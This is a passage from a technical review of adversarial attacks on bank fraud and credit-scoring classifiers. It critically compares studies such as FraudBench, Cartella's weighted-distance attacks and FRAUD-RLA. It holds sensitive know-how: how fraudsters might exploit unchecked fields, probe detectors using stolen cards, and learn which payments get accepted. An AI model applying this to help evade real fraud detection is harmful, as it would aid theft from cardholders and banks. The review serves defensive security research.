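| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories; no negative amounts or counts |
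| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula; open accounts ≤ total accounts; valid loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories; permitted ranges |

The models were XGBoost, a neural network with two hidden layers, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. For the main comparison, the researchers attacked the neural network with CAPGD, a white-box gradient method, under four protocols.

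With no constraints, the attack changes whatever it likes within its budget. With filtering, the same attack runs and a checker G then keeps only the valid records, {x′ : G(x′) = 1}. The other two protocols act during the search. When the program enforces the rules, it repairs the record after every step:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π_G( Proj_ε( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Δ⁽ᵗ⁾, x ) ).

Here t counts the steps and Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the attack's proposed change. Proj_ε brings the result back to within ε of the original x, and Π_G then adjusts the record so that it satisfies the rules again. For the loan, Π_G overwrites the instalment, so after a program lowers the amount to $9,000, it continues from a record with an instalment of $298.93. For a category, Π_G sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0.

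The fourth protocol adds a mask m, with a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for every other field. Before each step, the program replaces the proposed change with

Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ ← m ⊙ Δ⁽ᵗ⁾,

where ⊙ means multiplying field by field. If the attack proposes −0.05 for the loan amount and +0.08 for the number of open accounts, the mask (1, 0) leaves −0.05 and 0.

The budget was ε = 0.1 in standardised units, or a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical field. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $10,000, the attack could change the amount by up to $1,000. The table gives the number of changed predictions that came from valid records, averaged over three runs.

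| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Rules during the search | Rules and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, a tester who filters out invalid records after the attack would conclude that the network is almost immune, because filtering measures only how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to satisfy them. When the same attack works within the rules, with the same budget, it produces 2,832.3 valid changes, about 11% of the test records.

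The published version of CAPGD handles constraints. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a penalty for each constraint and a repair step after each iteration. Zeng, Bi and colleagues say they used CAPGD unmodified for the unconstrained runs, but only 0.1% of its Lending Club records were valid, so it probably ran without the constraints. The benchmark also counts any changed prediction as a success. A good loan that the model newly classes as a default, which no borrower would want, counts as much as a bad loan that gets through.

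### Why the mask helps one attack and cripples another

One would expect a mask to weaken an attack, since it takes options away. On IEEE-CIS it does, but on Lending Club the count goes up. The explanation lies in the filtered success rate, the share of changed predictions that come from valid records:

FSR = valid changed predictions / all changed predictions.

On Lending Club, the validity rate was 0.732 with rules alone, so the attack changed about 2,071 ÷ 0.732 ≈ 2,829 predictions in total. With the mask, the rate was 1 and the total was 2,832. The mask therefore made all the altered records valid while barely affecting how many predictions changed. The repair step mainly fixes the instalment, so the attack could still break other rules, for instance by raising open accounts above total accounts. Freezing the fields a borrower can't change presumably prevented this, and altering the remaining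 fields was enough to change the network's predictions.

On IEEE-CIS, the total fell from about 198 (93.7 ÷ 0.474) to 4.3. The network relied mostly on fields that the mask kept fixed. Zeng, Bi and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields that drive the prediction.

The small budget also prevents the attack from switching a category such as card type or device. Each entry in a one-hot category can move by at most 0.1, so (1, 0) can only become (0.9, 0.1), which the repair step turns back into (1, 0). The figure of 4.3 therefore applies to an attacker who makes small changes to numeric values, and the test doesn't cover a fraudster who pays from a different device.

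All the results with rules enforced during the search also come from a white-box attack on one neural network. Nobody ran that protocol with a black-box attack or on XGBoost, which banks are more likely to use. The best evidence that an attack can succeed using only the model's scores is still MoEvA2's 97.48% success rate, from 2021.

### Measuring damage when fraud is rare

In CCFD, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that labels every payment legitimate is 99.83% accurate but catches no fraud. Among 10,000 payments with 17 frauds, a useful model might flag 20 payments, 12 of them fraudulent. It would make 13 errors (8 legitimate payments flagged and 5 frauds missed), so its accuracy would be 99.87%, only 0.04 percentage points higher than the first model's.

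Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. Recall is the share of frauds the model flags, here 12 ÷ 17 = 71%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores roughly the share of frauds, about 0.002 on CCFD and 0.20 on Lending Club. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore far better than chance on CCFD but only modestly better on Lending Club.

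The unconstrained CAPGD attack cut the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS, from 0.308 to 0.105 on Lending Club and from 0.626 to 0.005 on Sparkov. On CCFD, PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598 even though no predictions changed, because the attack changed the ranking of payments but moved none across the threshold.

PR-AUC also doesn't measure whether the changed records are valid. On Lending Club it was 0.105 without rules, with rules, and with both rules and mask. That is close to the lowest possible value at that default rate, and it means the model ranked nearly every default below nearly every repaid loan. A tester also needs the count of valid changes, and Zeng, Bi and colleagues recommend reporting the two together.

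The CCFD figures are very uncertain. To save computing time, the researchers kept 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which left about 10 frauds in the CCFD test set. The PR-AUC of 0.598 has a standard deviation of 0.262 across only three runs.

### When the best model changes with the protocol

The Square Attack needs only scores, so it could run against all three kinds of model. The researchers tried it without constraints and with filtering. A higher PR-AUC means a more robust model.

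| Dataset | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

Filtering completely reverses the robustness ranking on IEEE-CIS, where the neural network goes from the most robust model without constraints to the least robust. On Lending Club, the ensemble narrowly overtakes XGBoost. The results on CCFD don't change because it has no rules to filter by.

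But the filtered scores are suspiciously close to the scores without any attack. For the neural network, they differ by at most 0.003 on these three datasets, so the filtered ranking probably reflects little more than how the models perform on untouched data. A bank can't learn from either row which model would best resist an attacker who keeps records valid.

A weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. On CCFD, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under the Square Attack, but HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.002, perhaps partly by making larger changes.

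Deep-learning models show similar problems. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluated more than 200 of them on five datasets. On one, Lending Club, two designs had similar accuracy, 68.3% and 66.4%, but a white-box attack that obeyed the rules for valid records reduced it to 0.0% and 53.6% respectively. With ordinary training, a model's resistance to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict its resistance to attacks that obey them. An attack that obeys the rules can still be weak. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), by the same three researchers, a model that detects phishing addresses kept 91.9% accuracy against an older rule-aware attack but only 10.9% against CAPGD.

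### Defences under the same protocol

FraudBench also compares defences, using the rules and mask for every dataset except CCFD. Adversarial training adds attacked records to the training data. Input clipping pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
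|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training does best on the three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, the trained network scores slightly higher under attack than the undefended network does without an attack (0.308). However, the researchers used the same attack at the same strength for training and testing. In 2021 experiments by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, retraining on Lending Club cut the success rate of their gradient attack from 9.85% to 2.70%, but MoEvA2 still succeeded 85.20% of the time.

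Clipping had little chance of working because the attack moves a number by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely takes it past the limit of three. Clipping also alters genuine extreme values, which may be some of the best signs of fraud. This could explain why the defence made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The ensemble figures are hard to interpret because Zeng, Bi and colleagues don't explain how a gradient attack handled the XGBoost part, which has no gradient.

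### Budgets in money

A change of a tenth of a standard deviation may cost an attacker nothing or a great deal, a limitation Zeng, Bi and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) replaced the limit on distance with a limit on the attacker's cost, c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c sums the cost of each change.

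A fixed limit still treats all targets alike. A limit of $30 rules out spending $40 to get a $2,000 payment accepted, but allows spending $25 on a $20 payment. The alternative is to require a minimum profit τ:

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where g is what the attacker gains if the record gets through.

One test on the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset used an attacker who sees the model's scores and can change only the card type, email domain and device. The search changes one field at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attack succeeded on 45.32% of records with a $10 spending limit, 56.57% with a $30 limit and 68.20% with no limit. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

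FraudBench found 4.3 valid changes on this same dataset with its mask. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but FraudBench's budget prevents swapping whole categories. A low count under one budget is therefore weak evidence about an attacker with a different budget.

The profits exclude the cost of searching for an attack. Kireev and colleagues note that their attacks take thousands of queries to the model, far more than a card thief could make. They also chose fields with no links between them, which avoids the instalment problem without solving it. On a home loan dataset, they report average profits of $400,000 to $600,000, but they let the applicant alter 28 of the 33 fields.

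In the same experiments, ignoring every field an attacker can change, as a bank might, lowered accuracy on IEEE-CIS from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Valid records that still look wrong

A record can obey every written rule and still look odd, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 past loans. Itzhakev and colleagues proposed two tests for such records in 2024, one for coherence and one for consistency.

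They also changed how the attack handles fields that depend on others in unknown ways. For each of these fields, a regression model trained on genuine records predicts the value from the rest of the record, and the attack writes in the prediction. A lender's loan instalment doesn't need this because the formula is known, but an internal risk score might. The method fails when two fields depend on each other, and it requires genuine records for training.

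The coherence test uses an anomaly detector, a program that learns what ordinary records look like and flags exceptions. Itzhakev and colleagues train one detector per class and compare each altered record with the class the model assigned to it. A fraudulent payment altered to pass as legitimate may look ordinary among all payments, because it still resembles other frauds, but stand out among legitimate ones. One of their detectors compresses and reconstructs each record, then flags it if the reconstruction error exceeds the class's mean by more than two standard deviations.

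The consistency check uses SHAP values, which measure how much each field contributed to the model's decision. If the email domain normally shifts the score of a legitimate payment by between −0.1 and 0.1 but shifts the score of an altered payment by −0.4, that field's contribution is unusual. The two reported measures are the share of altered records with at least one such field and the average number of such fields per record.

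The three datasets cover Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video streams, so none is financial. Both tests matter to a bank only if it also checks payments the model has accepted.

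## Testing fraud classifiers on stored transactions

Researchers usually test attacks on fraud classifiers offline. They train a model on a stored dataset, pick out the frauds it catches, and alter those records until the model accepts them. They can query the model freely and change columns that no customer could alter.

### Loan applications treated as frauds

In 2021, Cartella and colleagues adapted three image attacks to fraud detection, but they give detailed results only for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications, 700 accepted and 300 rejected. They counted the rejected applications as frauds because an attacker would want to turn a rejection into an acceptance. They report similar results on the IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments and on a confidential dataset.

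The attacks targeted an XGBoost model. At its original threshold, the model caught 38.1% of the risky applications in a validation set. A threshold of 0.192 raised this to 95.2%, but precision fell from 66.6% to 42.6%. The model correctly rejected 82 of the 300 applications in the test set and, judging by its precision, wrongly rejected about 111. The attacks had to get the 82 correctly rejected applications accepted.

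ZOO used the model's scores, while the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump used only its decisions. All three attacks had the true threshold and no stated query limit, and all three succeeded on every application. At first, some of the values they produced were impossible, such as a fraction where the form needs a whole number. The share was 87.0% for HopSkipJump, 47.6% for the Boundary Attack and 1.6% for ZOO. Correcting the values during the search removed all the impossible ones without lowering the success rate.

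The researchers then switched to their weighted distance, assuming that investigators check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount. Each change is multiplied by a weight,

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv],

where h is 1 for a field that investigators check and 0 otherwise, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 0.5, a checked field of importance 0.9 has a weight of 0.95, while an unchecked field of the same importance has a weight of 0.05. The search therefore prefers fields that influence the model but that nobody inspects.

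The table gives the total number of checked fields that each attack changed.

| Version of the attack | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible values corrected | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Weighted distance added | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| Four fields frozen as well | 228 | 418 | 153 |

The 64% reduction that the paper emphasises is the Boundary Attack's drop from 592 to 214. The reduction was about 16% for the other two attacks. ZOO changed fewer checked fields without the weighted distance than the Boundary Attack did with it, so the algorithm mattered more than the distance measure.

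The frozen fields were credit history, age, other debtors or guarantors, and a field that combines sex and marital status. The attack could change every other field, including some that a lender could verify. In one example, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a rejection into an acceptance. In the dataset's coding, the applicant went from having an account with less than 200 Deutschmarks to having no account. An applicant could not hide an account at the lending bank, though they might hide one at another bank.

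Cartella and colleagues also attacked a commercial fraud-detection system, but they disclose almost nothing about it. They used a surrogate model to help alter 44 frauds, then submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and automatically accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%.

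The difference between 100% and 13.6% is only a rough indication of how much unlimited queries help, because the two tests used different data. On stored data, the search continues until it fools the model it is querying. Each record had only one attempt against the commercial system, whose model the search had never queried. The researchers suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate, which would leave a larger margin for differences between it and the commercial model.

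### Card payments in anonymised columns

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same public dataset of real card payments that FraudBench calls CCFD. European cardholders made the payments over two days in 2013, and 492 of the payments were fraudulent. To protect the cardholders, the publisher kept only the time and amount and used principal component analysis, which combines the original fields into new ones, to replace all other fields with 28 anonymous columns, V1 to V28.

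The attack began with full access to a logistic regression model. This model calculates the probability of fraud, p, from a weighted sum of the columns, with weights w. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every column by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J).

For a fraud, the gradient of the loss, ∇J, is (p − 1)w. Since p is below 1, the formula becomes x′ = x − ε · sign(w), so every fraud moves by the same amount in the same direction.

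With ε = 2.2, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The test set contained about 98 frauds, so the model went from catching about 90 to about 55. The researchers then gave the 36 successful examples to a random forest trained on the same dataset, and it misclassified 34 of them. They report this as a transfer rate of 94%, but those 34 are about 38% of the roughly 90 frauds that the attack began with. The attack did not query the forest during the search, but the attacker needed the bank's training data to build the first model.

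The change is also much larger than the word "subtle" in the paper's abstract suggests. FGSM moved every column by 2.2. That is trivial for a time in seconds or for an amount that falls from 19.73 to 17.53, but it is more than six standard deviations for V28, which has a standard deviation of about 0.33 in this dataset. Fok and colleagues note that the time and amount hardly changed in one altered fraud and conclude that the attack targets the abstract columns, but it shifted all the columns equally. The paper doesn't compare the result with a random shift of the same size. Because fraud is so rare, a forest may well classify almost any record as legitimate once it no longer resembles the frauds in the training data, whichever way the record moved.

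Recall also stopped falling once ε passed 2.2. In logistic regression, the weighted sum falls in proportion to ε, so every fraud should eventually be classified as legitimate. This rules out Fok and colleagues' suggestion that larger changes may push records so far that they no longer affect the classification. Rounding may explain the plateau. When the model is extremely confident, the computer may store p as exactly 1, which makes the gradient (p − 1)w zero, and FGSM then leaves the record unchanged however large ε is. If so, the plateau is a fault in the attack, and 0.56 overstates the model's robustness.

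Anonymised columns raise a further problem, because an attacker has to change a payment and cannot change V1 directly. Suppose a bank has two fields, the amount a and the card's average spending h, both measured in standard deviations, and publishes them as

V1 = 0.8a + 0.6h and V2 = −0.6a + 0.8h.

Adding 2.2 to both V1 and V2 corresponds to raising the amount, a, by 0.44 and the average, h, by 3.08. Most of the change is in the average, which the bank computes from earlier payments. If the fraudster raises only the amount, by 0.44, V1 rises by 0.35 but V2 falls by 0.26 instead of rising. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the real dataset because the publisher kept the original fields secret.

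A result on these columns shows that the model classifies some nearby points differently, but it doesn't show whether any payment could produce those points. In a thesis on card fraud, Lunghi more generally doubts that solutions developed for computer vision apply to this field.

*Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Agarwal and Ratha, 2021) uses a simpler attack, which applies mathematical operations to the columns in the same way for every classifier, with no search tailored to one model. Agarwal and Ratha tried it on several traditional classifiers and altered columns individually to see which ones led to errors. This test is useful when the columns have names, since a bank can then check whether a customer controls the ones that cause errors.

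A later comparison table by Kazoom and colleagues includes this result but appears to list accuracy after the attack as a success rate. For a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, the table gives an accuracy of 86.13% before the attack and a "success rate" of 86.12%. If the second figure is the accuracy after the attack, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

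Labelled payments are hard for an outsider to get. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reduces the need for them with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled set and many unlabelled records. The attacker trains a surrogate this way, solves an optimisation problem to find altered frauds, and uses them against the target. On two real datasets, all six supervised models largely lost their ability to recognise fraud, while two unsupervised models were less affected.

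An unsupervised model learns what is normal without using fraud labels, so its decision boundary may differ greatly from that of a surrogate trained to separate fraud from genuine payments. This would explain why the examples transferred poorly, but such models may still be vulnerable, because an attacker who knew that a bank used one could build a surrogate of the same kind. A model's performance can also drop only slightly under attack because it caught few frauds to begin with.

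### Adding purchases to a customer's history

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a customer makes extra purchases, since customers can't edit the bank's existing records. The models take as input a customer's purchases in order, each with an amount and a merchant category code, such as the code for a drugstore or a cash machine. Two of the models predict the customer's age group, one predicts whether the customer will leave the bank, and one predicts default on a consumer loan. None detects fraud, and customers have an obvious reason to cheat only the loan model.

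The attacker trains a surrogate on 35% of the data, and the target learns from the other 65%. In the main version of the attack:

1. The attacker adds a few random purchases to the end of the sequence.
2. The surrogate represents each merchant code as a list of numbers. FGSM shifts those numbers for an added purchase in the direction that increases the surrogate's error.
3. The result seldom matches a real code exactly, so the program substitutes the closest one.
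4. The attacker repeats this for the other added purchases and then tries the whole sequence on the target.

The search itself doesn't query the target model, but it needs a lot of data. For the loan model, 35% of the dataset is about 116,000 customers, with their purchases and repayment outcomes. An ordinary borrower would not have such records, but an insider or a rival lender might.

The table shows the share of predictions that changed. GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary. A CNN (convolutional network) applies the same small filters along the whole sequence. In the white-box column, the attacker knows the target model's parameters.

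| What the model predicts | Purchases added | White-box, GRU | GRU surrogate, GRU target | CNN surrogate, LSTM target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, dataset 1 | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age group, dataset 2 | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Customer leaving | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

On the loan data, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with access to the model's parameters and 56% without it, even though the surrogate had the same design as the target and was trained on the same bank's data. With a surrogate of a different design, the success rate was 36%, though the target was also different. Fursov and colleagues write that attacks become markedly less effective when the designs differ, but this attack's success rate rose on two of the four datasets. They suggest that recurrent networks give more weight to the latest purchases, which would help an attack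 that adds purchases to the end of the sequence.

They also state that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time. Their black-box results for GRU models show this on only one dataset, the second age dataset, where a variant that adds two purchases one at a time changed 88% of predictions. A few random purchases might also have changed some predictions. The GRU on the first age dataset assigned only 56.2% of customers to the correct one of four groups, so many customers were probably already near a boundary between groups.

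The purchases do not have to be expensive. In a separate test on the first age dataset, one extra purchase changed between 80% and 99% of predictions at spending limits from 300 to 100,000, with no steady trend as the limit rose. But in the main black-box test on the same data, four purchases changed only 53% of predictions. The paper does not explain the difference, though the spending test may have given the attacker more access to the model.

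A bank could detect this attack fairly easily. A second network, trained to tell altered sequences from real ones, was right at least 99% of the time when FGSM had chosen the added purchases. On the first age dataset, the attack used only 8% of the available merchant codes, which probably made it stand out. The detector's accuracy was only 42% to 66% when the attack replaced earlier purchases with plausible ones suggested by a language model, but a customer couldn't carry out that attack because it requires changing past purchases. The 99% figure applies to attacks like those the detector had trained on, and an attacker who knew about the detector would have reason to choose more varied purchases.

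### Altering honest customers' records as well

Fursov and colleagues, like FraudBench, count every changed prediction as a success, even when the change makes a reliable borrower look likely to default. Attacking both reliable borrowers and likely defaulters can also distort a test of a defence. This appears to have happened in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans. It tests logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network used in language models) against FGSM and a related gradient attack.

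ROC AUC measures the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Logistic regression scored 0.904 when trained and tested on unaltered records. After training on altered records, it scored 0.947 to 0.948 on test records altered in the same way. The neural network reached 0.952 to 0.959 and the transformer up to 0.980.

An attack shouldn't make loans easier to classify, so a higher score after the attack suggests the alterations reveal the true label. FGSM uses that label to decide which way to change each record. If it raises the stated income of every borrower who defaulted and lowers that of every borrower who repaid, a model trained on such records can learn to recognise the alteration. Real attacks don't provide this clue, because reliable borrowers have no reason to make themselves look risky. A better test would alter only the applications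 of borrowers who defaulted and prepare the attack against the retrained model.

### Whether trees or neural networks resist better

Banks often choose between tree models and neural networks, but the older studies provide little evidence on which is safer. Cartella and colleagues give details only for XGBoost, while Fursov and colleagues attacked only networks. Fok and colleagues transferred adversarial examples from logistic regression to a random forest and did not test a neural network.

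Newer tests give mixed results on which kind of model is more robust. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues found that the neural network withstood the unconstrained Square Attack better than XGBoost on one dataset and worse on two others. Kazoom and colleagues' attack defeated both kinds of model almost every time. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that XGBoost was more susceptible than an LSTM to the same random noise, but that a more elaborate attack succeeded 99% of the time against both.

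The results disagree partly because tree models and neural networks respond differently to the same search. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which uses security data rather than payments, found XGBoost highly susceptible to the Square Attack but barely affected by ZOO. ZOO needs a slope to follow, and a tree model's output is flat between thresholds. The Square Attack searches randomly, so it can cross a threshold without a slope. A tester who ran only ZOO would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model was robust.

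Retraining XGBoost on records altered by the Square Attack made it more resistant to that attack but slightly more vulnerable to ZOO. According to the study, this is because the retrained model's output changes more smoothly, which gives ZOO more of a gradient to follow.

Gradient attacks need a surrogate to attack a tree model, and a poor surrogate can make the tree look safer than it is. Biarese's thesis on online banking fraud compared four gradient-based algorithms with a decision-based one against five models. The gradient-based attacks still stole money but were far less effective unless the attacker knew everything about the detection system. Biarese attributes this to the less precise surrogate they relied on. The simulations tested poisoning attacks, so they support the point about surrogates only indirectly.

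Tree models also differ in how well they resist attack. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared several kinds on IEEE-CIS. Gradient-boosted trees were much less accurate than random forests on unaltered records but did better under attack. Two methods designed to make forests robust, Groot and Robust RF, consistently improved resistance. Two other defences did poorly on the fraud data, although they did fairly well on a dataset of radar signals. The study set the size of the permitted changes so that attacks on normally trained models would reach a chosen success rate, so its figures compare training methods and don't estimate how often a fraudster would succeed.

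This evidence does not support a general ranking of trees and networks. A bank comparing its own candidate models should run the same attacks on both, with the same fields open to change, and include at least one attack that queries the tree model directly without using gradients. Each model's lowest score under these attacks is a better guide than its average.

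## When every query is a real payment

In a live payment system, each query is an attempted fraud, and the fraudster may lose the card if the payment is blocked. The toy search for the model's boundary took only six queries, but four were blocked, which could mean four lost cards.

Even when a payment is accepted, the fraudster can't be sure it has escaped detection. Investigators often review suspicious payments before the bank blocks a card, as Lunghi and colleagues explained in 2023, so the bank may still block the card later. Automatic checks also limit how often anyone can use one card.

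The fraudster usually can't see the past payments behind the aggregated features either. *Credit card fraud scenarios*, a chapter of the open textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook*, explains that people who steal card details usually sell them to other criminals. The details typically include the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address, none of which shows how the owner normally spends.

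### Learning and earning

Suppose a fraudster can use each stolen card once. The bank accepts 60% of €50 payments, so each attempt earns €30 on average. The fraudster has never tried €100. There is a one-in-four chance that the bank accepts 70% of €100 payments, which would earn €70 per attempt on average. Otherwise it accepts 5%, which would earn €5. The first €100 payment would therefore earn 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 5 = €21.25 on average, less than a €50 payment.

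Trying €100 on 10 cards costs 10 × (30 − 21.25) = €87.50 in expected earnings, but will almost certainly show which case is true. A fraudster who starts with 100 cards then has 90 left, and a one-in-four chance of earning €40 more on each is worth €900. A fraudster who starts with 12 has only two left, so the information is worth €20. In this example, testing pays only for a fraudster with at least 19 cards.

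Lunghi and colleagues extended this reasoning to a fraudster with unlimited cards. Such a fraudster could use each card only once while learning, so delayed blocks wouldn't matter, and could work fast enough to finish before the model changed. The researchers left open how many cards would make the threat realistic.

### Reading the victim's payments first

An attacker can also learn before making the first payment. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) simulates this for online bank transfers. The attacker infects a customer's device with malware, or tricks the customer into giving away login details, and can then read a month of past transfers and send new ones.

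The attacker also needs a set of bank transactions to train a surrogate, usually a random forest. For each planned fraud, the attacker chooses an amount and a time, calculates the aggregated features that the transfer would produce, and runs them through the surrogate. The attacker sends only the transfers that the surrogate classifies as legitimate.

The researchers compared three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker knows neither the bank's model nor its features and trains the surrogate on an older dataset, although in one variant the attacker has the bank's own training data. A grey-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features, and a white-box attacker has an exact copy of the model.

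Both datasets came from one banking group and covered about 549,000 transfers from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. All the transfers were genuine, so the researchers added artificial frauds with advice from banking experts. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, about as many as a bank can inspect by hand.

The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some of the detailed results are as low as 45%. The table shows results for the black-box attacker with the older dataset. The ranges cover three plans: 20 transfers of €2,500 per customer, 10 of €10,000 and five of €15,000.

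| Detector | Ordinary artificial frauds missed | Attack transfers missed | Attacks on a customer detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Autoencoder and random forest | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

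The high evasion rates against BankSealer are weak evidence of the attack's strength, because BankSealer already missed 88.5% of the ordinary frauds. The bank was using this system at the time, and the researchers kept its analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious. The XGBoost results are more worrying, because that model caught ordinary frauds almost as well as the random forest but missed far more of the attack transfers. The random forest was the hardest to evade, even though the surrogate was also a random forest, which should have helped the attacker.

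Evasion rates for single transfers overstate the attacker's prospects, because every additional transfer gives the bank another chance to notice the attack. With 20 planned transfers per customer, 63% of those sent got past the random forest, but the bank detected 93% of the attacks. With five planned transfers, the evasion rate was 62%, but the bank detected only 68% of the attacks. The evasion rates also leave out transfers the attacker never sent because the surrogate rejected them, about 40% of those planned in the 20-transfer version.

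Extra knowledge helped surprisingly little. The evasion rate against the random forest was 57–59% for an attacker with the bank's training data and 52–65% for one who knew the model's features. The white-box attacker reached 100% by design, since the surrogate was identical to the bank's model and the attacker sent only payments the surrogate accepted.

The approach depends on reading the victim's account, which is much harder than buying a card number. Carminati and colleagues doubt that the approach would be easy to use, because banks guard their transaction data closely and an attacker who is caught risks prosecution. The experiments also don't show whether a surrogate trained on another bank's data would work.

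### Imitating ordinary payments

Researchers first developed mimicry attacks against intrusion detectors. In 2025, Lunghi and colleagues used a simple version as a baseline for comparison with their own attack, FRAUD-RLA. In this baseline, the attacker fits a statistical distribution to a sample of payments, then draws from it the values of the fields they control in each fraudulent payment. Some versions treat every field separately, while others capture links between fields, such as larger amounts at luxury shops.

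They tested these versions on payments generated by a program that simulates customers and terminals. When the attacker controlled every field, including the aggregates, the versions with links got past a random forest 83–86% of the time, and the others 66–69%. When the attacker controlled only the payment's own details, every version's success rate fell to 23–26%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 payments to the full training set made almost no difference, so a small leak would give the attacker nearly all the benefit of having the full set.

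Mimicry doesn't learn from the bank's answers. After 100 refusals, the attacker draws the next payment from the same distribution as the first.

### Learning from every accepted or blocked payment

FRAUD-RLA starts without any sample of payments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Each payment is a separate decision problem with one step. The program sees the known features x_k, chooses the controllable ones x_c without seeing the hidden ones x_u, and receives

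r = 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u),

which is 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it. The program's aim is to maximise the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of payments, including those it makes while still learning.

A neural network turns x_k into a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the program draws x_c from the normal distribution N(μ, Σ). The program tries many kinds of payment when the distribution is wide and repeats what has worked when it is narrow. The covariance lets the program learn which values go together.

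A second network predicts the reward, V(x_k), and the program compares the prediction with the result:

A = r − V(x_k).

If the prediction was 0.3, an accepted payment gives an A of 0.7 and makes similar choices more likely, while a blocked payment gives an A of −0.3 and makes them less likely. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each update so that a few lucky payments don't change the program's behaviour too much.

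The table gives the average success rate on the synthetic payments, counted from the first attempt.

| Aggregates hidden from the attacker | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; attacker controls all fields | Neural network | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| None; attacker controls all fields | Random forest | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
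| Customer | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Customer | Random forest | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Customer and terminal | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Customer and terminal | Random forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

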